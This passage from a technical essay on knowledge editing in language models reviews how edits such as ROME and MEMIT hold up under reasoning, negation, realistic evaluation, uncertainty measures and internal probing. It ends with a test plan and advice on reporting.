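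The smallest model is also a problem for the explanation. It has only half a billion parameters, yet with ROME it reaches three quarters of Qwen3.5-9B's score. Either this kind of two-step question requires little reasoning ability, or much of the success comes from something else, such as letting the model write a full reply instead of scoring a fixed ending.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the chat test changed the prompt format, the answer length and the scoring method all at once. The older EVOKE measure counts how often the edit's new object, such as "Steve Jobs", is more probable than the right answer, such as "Reed College". With ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, this happened on 30.2 percent of multi-hop questions. On the other 69.8 percent, the right answer was already more probable than the new object, although a third answer, such as "Harvard", could still have been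 more probable than either. Comparing short and full replies in the same chat format, with the same judge, would measure the benefit of reasoning more directly.

The same ROME-edited Qwen3.5-9B also preferred the new object on 67 percent of questions about the subject's other relations. That figure is based on probabilities, and the chat test did not include those questions, so it's unclear whether reasoning would correct the errors. Some edits also damaged the models' writing. Fine-tuning reduced Mistral-7B's fluency score from 98.6 to 21.4, which makes it hard to claim that $C$ stayed the same in that model.

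### Reasoning that undoes an edit

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, one reply that scored zero stated the new fact, then retracted it and answered from the old one. Other experiments suggest this can be a common problem. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues edited Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They used 341 counterfactual edits from MQuAKE and the 38 edits in FictBio, which are realistic changes, such as a new head of government, but with invented people in the new roles.

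The table shows how often the edited model stated the new fact when asked for it directly, first without and then with step-by-step reasoning:

| Method | FictBio, no reasoning | FictBio, reasoning | MQuAKE, no reasoning | MQuAKE, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.3 | 5.3 | 78.0 | 24.7 |
| MEMIT | 91.2 | 9.6 | 93.2 | 28.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.5 | 17.5 | 97.6 | 35.5 |

These questions need no second fact, so difficulty combining facts can't explain the failure. When the model reasoned, the new fact usually disappeared altogether. With ROME on FictBio, reasoning raised the share of neighbouring facts that the model answered correctly from 76.3 to 88.6 percent. Reasoning seems to have moved the model back towards its unedited behaviour, which would restore correct answers about neighbouring facts but also the old answer about the edited one.

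Scores fell furthest on the realistic set, so implausible edits can't be the main cause. Wording may explain more, because a model that reasons will often restate a question in its own words, and even without reasoning, ROME's success on FictBio was only 37.7 percent on rephrased questions. Reasoning may also produce text related to the old fact. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that adding "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" to a prompt could make an edited model return to its original answer. A model that mentions Bill Gates while reasoning about Microsoft could cause the same reversal.

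These results don't directly contradict those of Ye and colleagues, who made one edit at a time in smaller models. Gao and colleagues installed all the facts in a set together, and interference between the edits may have weakened each one. But they also tested Llama-3.1-70B, which produces much shorter reasoning, and its scores fell less, with success going from 91.2 to 28.9 percent for ROME on FictBio. So a model that tends to reason more doesn't necessarily make better use of an edit.

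Models that process images can reject an edit even when they are given the new fact. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tested Vision-R1, which writes its reasoning in a marked section before the answer. In one example, the new fact was that the building in a photograph was Brasenose College, Oxford, but the photograph showed the distinctive library of a Mexican university. The model recognized the library, noted the contradiction and rejected the new fact.

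For this test the researchers put the new fact in the prompt, so a failure to store it couldn't explain the results. The model then saw new photographs of the same subjects. It gave the new answer and based its reasoning on the edit in 57.2 percent of cases when the image was compatible with the fact, but in only 10.8 percent when the image contradicted it. Trusting the photograph is ordinarily sensible, but a counterfactual edit requires the model to ignore good evidence.

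### Edits that damage the procedure

Weight changes can also disrupt the model's reasoning. With prompt-based editing, 85.5 percent of Vision-R1's replies had the correct format, a reasoning section followed by an answer, but none did after editing with fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE (which trains a separate copy of some weights for edited facts). The wrong format doesn't prove that the reasoning was bad, but 18.5 to 68 percent of replies from these weight-edited models were also repetitive or garbled. The experiment did not include ROME or MEMIT.

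*Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) compared models' reasoning paths before and after an edit. If only the facts changed and $C$ stayed the same, the similarity should be close to 1. No tested method, including MEMIT with step-by-step reasoning, exceeded 0.65. Most of the methods supplied new facts through the prompt, so reasoning paths can change without damage to the weights.

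Plain fine-tuning can teach a model to state an edited fact but make it less likely to reason with that fact. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on questions and short answers, the model stated the MQuAKE edits in 99.3 percent of cases, even when told to reason. But it answered only 27.1 percent of the multi-hop questions correctly, and it wrote less reasoning about edited facts.

### Training facts to survive reasoning

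Gao and colleagues' own method teaches the model to reason with the new facts. They turn each fact into a short news story. The unedited model then writes multi-hop questions that depend on the fact and answers them with the story in its prompt. A copy of the model learns to give the same responses, usually without seeing the story. The method adds training data, about 30 to 55 questions per fact in these two sets, to make the new fact available to $C$ rather than to list every consequence.

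For realistic facts, training on the final answers alone was enough. On 32 FictBio questions that each required two or three new facts, accuracy was 71.9 percent without reasoning and 99.0 percent with it, as the compositional argument predicts. For counterfactual facts, reasoning lowered accuracy on the MQuAKE multi-hop questions from 89.0 percent to 43.6 percent. In one case, the model output the edited fact that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, then described it as "fictional" and reverted to the pre-edit fact.

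Training on complete reasoning as well as answers raised accuracy with reasoning to 83.0 percent. The stories also mattered, because when the researchers supplied only a bare fact, the model's training examples sometimes described it as something the user wanted the model to assume, despite conflicting real-world knowledge. The edited model learned to treat such a fact as a temporary premise.

Slocum and colleagues' synthetic documents also described each fact more fully, and the beliefs they implanted in the same model, Qwen3-32B, survived even when the researchers asked for up to 30 steps of reasoning. In one trace, the model mentioned the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still settled on the implanted figure of 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little incentive to criticize their firm beliefs. Whether an edit survives reasoning therefore depends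 heavily on how the editor taught the fact, as well as on the model's ability to reason.

### What a reasoned answer leaves undetermined

Let $t$ be the reasoning that a model writes before its answer $a$. The probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning the model might write:

$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_t P(t\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,t)$$

Suppose a model is edited to say that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft, then asked which university Microsoft's founder attended. If it names Jobs in 80 percent of its reasoning, answers "Reed College" in 95 percent of those cases, and never gives that answer otherwise, its overall accuracy is 76 percent. The step from Jobs to Reed College uses old knowledge, so the edit doesn't need to change it. But the edit text doesn't determine how often the model names Jobs, because it doesn't include the university question. With reasoning, the problem is no longer how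 to choose the right final answer, but how to recall the new fact at the right moment and keep using it.

A correct answer also reveals little about the internal change. Once the model has written "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs", it can use the name in the text to infer that the founder attended Reed College, whichever internal change produced the sentence. Even a lookup table that intercepts only the exact edit prompt would succeed whenever the model wrote that prompt in its reasoning. This helps an editor who only needs correct reasoned answers, because many different edits would work.

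The same edits can give different results when the model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on separate invented facts. The models recalled the individual facts perfectly and combined them well when they could write out the steps. Without written reasoning, their accuracy on questions that required combining the facts was no better than chance. That task is harder than the Microsoft edit, where only one of the two facts is new, but it shows how much answers with and without written reasoning can differ. An edited model might name Reed College in a full reply and Harvard when a program requests a single word.

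## Testing which solution an edit has produced

If an edited model names Steve Jobs as the founder of Microsoft, the edit has met the request, but every other member of the solution set would also meet it. To find out which solution an edit has produced, a tester needs questions whose answers would differ from one solution to another.

Suppose a tester considers two solutions equally likely. One changed only Microsoft's founder to Steve Jobs, and the other makes the model answer "Steve Jobs" to most questions about Microsoft. Both would produce the same answer about who founded the company, so the tester asks when it was founded. If a model with the narrow change answers "1975" 90 percent of the time, and a model with the broad change does so 25 percent of the time, then an answer of "1975" raises the probability of the narrow change from 50 to 78 percent.

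### A test plan for the Microsoft edit

Each row of this plan names two solutions and the answer that each predicts. For simplicity, it leaves Paul Allen aside.

| Question or prompt | One solution and its answer | Another solution and its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who established Microsoft? | The edit covers the fact: Steve Jobs | The edit covers one wording: Bill Gates |
| When was Microsoft founded? | Only the founder changed: 1975 | Microsoft now leads to Jobs: Steve Jobs |
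| Who founded Amazon? | Only Microsoft's founder changed: Jeff Bezos | Founders in general now lead to Jobs: Steve Jobs |
| Microsoft was not founded by | The model uses the whole sentence: anyone except Jobs | The model ignores "not": Steve Jobs |
| True or false: Bill Gates founded Microsoft. | Jobs replaced Gates: false | Jobs joined Gates: true |
| Which companies did Steve Jobs found? | The fact works in both directions: the list includes Microsoft | It works in one direction: the list omits Microsoft |
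| Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? (one-word answer) | The new fact reaches its consequences: Reed | The change is isolated: Harvard |
| The same question, with step-by-step reasoning | The new fact survives reasoning: Reed College | The model returns to the old fact: Harvard |
| Did Steve Jobs co-found Apple? | Jobs kept his own history: yes | Jobs and Gates traded lives: no |

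If the edit has to hold up under argument, the tester can add the challenges that Slocum and colleagues used to measure belief depth. For relations with several correct objects, Hsueh and colleagues describe a check that compares each object's probability before and after the edit. The check could show that Allen had become a less likely answer, although he was not part of the request.

The tester should also put every question to the unedited model, to avoid blaming the edit for errors the model was already making. One EVOKE test states the new fact and then asks about another subject. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, unedited Llama-3.1-8B already wrongly preferred the new object in 30.9 percent of these cases, compared with 45.2 percent after ROME and 72.3 percent after MEMIT.

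### Negation and true-or-false questions

Standard benchmarks rarely include questions in which a single word such as "not" makes the new object the wrong answer. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine locate-then-edit methods on such questions, making 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. One edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The researchers then prompted the model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and with the same words followed by "not". They also ran the reverse experiment, training the edit to produce "English" after "is not".

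The table shows how often, in percent, Llama-3-8B produced the new object after MEMIT edits. The scores in the two mismatched columns should be low.

| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" (mismatched) | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" (mismatched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
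| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

Such failures are easy to explain from how these methods work. They write the new vector at the end of the subject's name, where it is the same whether the prompt continues with "is" or "is not", so only later computation can distinguish the two prompts. The vector is optimized to produce "English" after "is", but the objective has no term for "is not", so the answer to the negated prompt is unconstrained.

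Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they describe a complete collapse on all four datasets. When the edit used "is", Llama-3 produced the new object after "is not" in at most 8.2 percent of Wiki-Counterfact cases with any of the nine methods. The main comparison also lacks scores for the unedited models. Before the edit, "is not English" was true of Darrieux, so some models may already have favoured that ending.

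The researchers also turned each new fact into a statement and asked the edited model whether it was true or false. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B produced the new object in 93.4 percent of cases but judged only 37.3 percent of the statements correctly. The right answer was always "true", so a model that always answered "true" would have scored perfectly. A tester can avoid this problem by pairing the new fact, such as "Steve Jobs founded Microsoft", with the one it replaced, "Bill Gates founded Microsoft", which the edited model should judge false.

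Liu and colleagues compare these edits to adversarial attacks, which change a model's output by exploiting patterns unrelated to meaning. They argue that precise editing inherently encourages such shortcuts. Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that current methods often connect a subject to an object largely regardless of the words between them. They acknowledge that an edit could pass their tests and still rely on a shortcut.

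### Letting the model write its own answer

Many editing benchmarks use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens while testing each new one. If the correct answer is "Steve Jobs" and the model begins with "Bill", the benchmark still feeds it "Steve" and checks whether it continues with "Jobs". The model can get half the marks for an answer it would not have written.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such conditions inflate the results. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, and tried to correct each model's wrong answers by editing it. With realistic testing, six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat had an average success rate of 38.5 percent, compared with about 96 percent under the usual conditions. GRACE and WISE, which keep their edits in added components, did especially badly. The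 other four methods, which change the original weights, averaged 52 percent.

In a controlled experiment with 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B, the researchers varied the test conditions. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Test condition | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt alone, teacher forcing, partial credit | 100 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Add task instructions to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
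| Let the model continue from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Have a language model judge the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Stop cutting the answer off at the correct length | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

The final change had the largest effect. Once the models could keep writing, they often repeated the answer or added irrelevant or false text. One model gave April 1st as the date of April Fools' Day, then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". A tester should record each kind of error separately, because a model that writes "Steve Jobs Steve Jobs" has a different problem from one that goes on to describe Gates founding the company. Scores also depend on the setup. In the paper's main experiment, ROME reached 69.1 percent on the same model.

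The test should come after the last planned edit. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, the success rates of ROME and MEMIT under realistic evaluation were at most 0.2 percent on all three models tested.

### Uncertainty and confidence

An edited model may answer correctly once but give different answers when the tester repeats or rewords the question. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, sampled several answers to several paraphrases of each question. They measured how much the answers varied for the same wording and how much their meaning varied between wordings. The average of these is the uncertainty $U$, and its relative growth after an edit is

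$$\Delta U=\frac{U_{\text{after}}-U_{\text{before}}}{U_{\text{before}}}$$

If $U$ rises from 0.20 to 0.29, for example, the growth is 45 percent.

Uncertainty grew by 12 to 87 percent in every reported combination of model, dataset and method. On zsRE with Llama-3-8B, single edits increased it by 44 percent with ROME, 42 percent with MEMIT and 31 percent with AlphaEdit. In one example, an edit about whether the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams led the model to write that his teammate Stephen Curry had won a championship with the Toronto Raptors. The standard locality score was still perfect, because such scores often depend on only the first token of the answer.

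Greater uncertainty isn't enough to show that an edit damaged stored knowledge. Gu and colleagues attribute the increase in uncertainty to interference from the weight change. But one of their methods, IKE, leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt, and it raised uncertainty by 40 percent on the same dataset and model.

The study also compared uncertainty with human ratings, using 20 main questions and related questions about neighbouring facts. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average rating fell by 0.43 points after AlphaEdit, 0.60 after ROME and 0.68 after MEMIT. Uncertainty grew by 35 percent after AlphaEdit, 54 percent after ROME and 43 percent after MEMIT. Both measures show that answers got worse, but they rank the harm from ROME and MEMIT in opposite order.

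Low uncertainty can also be misleading, because a model that answers "Steve Jobs" to every question about Microsoft is consistent. The measure is most useful for finding edits that depend on a particular wording, and a tester still has to check whether the answers are right.

Edits can also be tested for their effect on confidence. A model is underconfident if it is right more often than its probabilities suggest, for instance if it answers 90 percent of questions correctly but gives those answers an average probability of 70 percent. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, tested ten models on paraphrases of edited facts. ROME and IKE made most of them more underconfident, while the results for MEND were inconsistent. The researchers suggest that an edit succeeds once the new answer is much more probable than the others, so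 nothing raises its probability further to match the accuracy.

An edited model can be underconfident in the new object when it is the right answer and overconfident when it is the wrong one. For example, the model can give "Steve Jobs" too little probability as the founder of Microsoft and too much as the year the company was founded. The evidence that edited models give the new object far too much probability came from questions of the second kind, so a tester should measure confidence separately for each kind. Since calibration compares averages over many questions, a probability of 70 percent for "Steve Jobs" doesn't by itself mean that a particular edit has failed.

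### Detecting an edit from internal vectors

Edits can also leave traces inside a model. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tests whether a classifier can distinguish edited facts from unedited ones in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. The classifier used either the model's final internal vector or its 1,000 highest next-token probabilities, and it was trained on 126 facts, half of them edited. The study included only edits for which the new object was the most probable answer to a paraphrase.

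The table shows the results for GPT-J on zsRE. The F1 score combines the share of edited facts that the classifier detected with the share of its detections that were correct. Guessing would score about 50.

| Editing method | F1 from the final vector | F1 from the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 46.3 |
| ROME | 96.8 | 96.4 |
| MEMIT | 80.2 | 86.7 |
| MEND | 60.4 | 81.9 |
| MALMEN | 49.7 | 74.0 |

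Plots of the final vectors showed a similar pattern, with edited and unedited facts separating clearly after ROME and less clearly after MEMIT, but not after MEND or the more recent learned editor MALMEN. Edits that pass the same paraphrase test can therefore differ internally in ways a simple classifier can detect.

The low scores for the learned editors don't show that their edits left no trace in the final vector. The model computes its next-token probabilities from that vector, so any information in the probabilities must also be in the vector. With so few training examples, the classifier failed to find it. The conditions also differed between methods, since the researchers made ROME and MEND edits one at a time but used MEMIT and MALMEN to install 1,000 facts at once.

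Successful detection also may not show which solution an edit produced. The study attributes ROME's clear separation to the high probability that edited models give the new object. The classifier may have detected only this high probability, which doesn't show whether the edit changed the founder of Microsoft or connected everything about Microsoft to Jobs. A detectable edit isn't necessarily a bad one, either. MEND's edits were harder to detect than ROME's, but in Ye and colleagues' experiments they caused far more errors about other subjects.

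### Recovering the old fact

An edit may have replaced the old fact or merely stopped it from reaching the output. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to reverse ROME edits without knowing what they were or having the original weights. They reasoned that an edit adds a strong pattern to the edited weight matrix, so they removed the patterns with the largest singular values. Removing 11 restored GPT-2 XL's original next token in 94.5 percent of cases. Removing 15 did so in 80 percent of cases for Llama-3-8B, but the rate for Qwen2.5-7B never exceeded 63 percent.

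Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for weights that many edits depend on. They trained a single mask on 3,000 edits to set selected weights in the edited matrix to zero, then tested it on 1,700 other edits. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the mask zeroed 10 percent of the matrix, and the old object was then more probable than the new one in 82 percent of the test edits, compared with 0.2 percent without the mask. For MEMIT, zeroing 4.5 percent of one edited matrix had the same effect in 74 percent of cases.

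Holmov and colleagues conclude that these methods suppress old facts instead of overwriting them. The mask was the same for every edit, so it couldn't have stored the old answers, and enough information to produce them must have survived elsewhere in the model. This is less surprising because the edits left most layers untouched. Recovering an answer after removing weights doesn't prove that the old fact influences the edited model in normal use. But some prompts can bring the old answer back without any change to the weights. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* links these reversals to attention heads in later layers that carry information about the original answer to the end of the prompt.

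How much the surviving information matters depends on the purpose of the edit. If the old fact was private, an edit that anyone with the weights can reverse has failed, but what survives may be harmless if users only need correct answers about Microsoft.

### Changing a representation to test it

Replacing an internal vector and observing the effect gives stronger evidence than detecting a difference. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* applies this method to the phrase, such as "the founder of Microsoft", that links the two steps of a multi-hop question. The test compares the vector at the end of that phrase with the unedited model's vectors for "This is about Steve Jobs" and "This is about Bill Gates".

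Fine-tuned models almost always recalled the edited fact when asked directly. But at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the linking phrase's vector was closer to the new entity's vector than to the old one's in only 38 percent of questions, up from 23 percent before the edit. Replacing it with the new entity's vector raised multi-hop accuracy to about 54 percent, from 21 to 28 percent depending on the editing method. Inserting the vector of the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent accuracy. The model could therefore carry out the second step when given a suitable representation, but the edit usually had not produced one.

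The paper's own editing method, LEGIBLE, trains the model to make the linking phrase resemble the new entity, so a small distance between the two is weak evidence in the method's favour. Accuracy on multi-hop questions is better evidence, because the training included no such questions. It was 71 percent with LEGIBLE and 30 percent with ordinary fine-tuning.

These experiments connect an internal difference to a difference in behaviour, which detection alone doesn't do. But they don't show that the model has only one way to represent the new founder, because other vectors, or changes at other layers, might produce the same answers.

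### What a finite test leaves open

Asking more questions can never narrow the solution set to a single internal change, because some changes, such as reordering an MLP's neurons, don't affect any answer. Even models that compute different functions can give the same answers to all nine questions in the test plan but different answers to a tenth.

Random sampling can put a probable upper limit on an edited model's error rate. If a tester draws 100 questions at random and the model answers them all correctly, its error rate is probably below 3 percent, because a model with a 3 percent error rate would pass all 100 only about 5 percent of the time. This assumes that the sample represents what users will ask. The test also doesn't show which questions the model would get wrong, and a 3 percent error rate would still mean 30,000 wrong answers in a million.

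Internal tests can rule out more candidates, but they require further assumptions. Using a detector assumes that it works on edits it wasn't trained on, and using a vector from "This is about Steve Jobs" as a standard assumes that it fairly reflects how the model represents him. Méloux and colleagues found that even interventions on a fixed network can leave several explanations consistent with the results.

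A report on the Microsoft edit should therefore include:

- **The specification:** whether Jobs replaces Gates or joins him, and which consequences the editor left undecided.
- **The method:** the layers it changed, the learning rate, and the text or facts it used to limit other changes.
- **The tests:** the exact questions, the reply format, and the scores before and after the edit.
- **The assumptions:** for example, that the chosen paraphrases represent the way users will ask.
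- **The gaps:** untested languages, relations and reasoning tasks, and any later edits that could interfere.

The conclusion should also match the evidence. If a model names Steve Jobs in 48 of 50 wordings and Reed College in 30 of 50 reasoned replies, a tester can report those scores but can't conclude from them alone that the model now represents Jobs as the founder of Microsoft.
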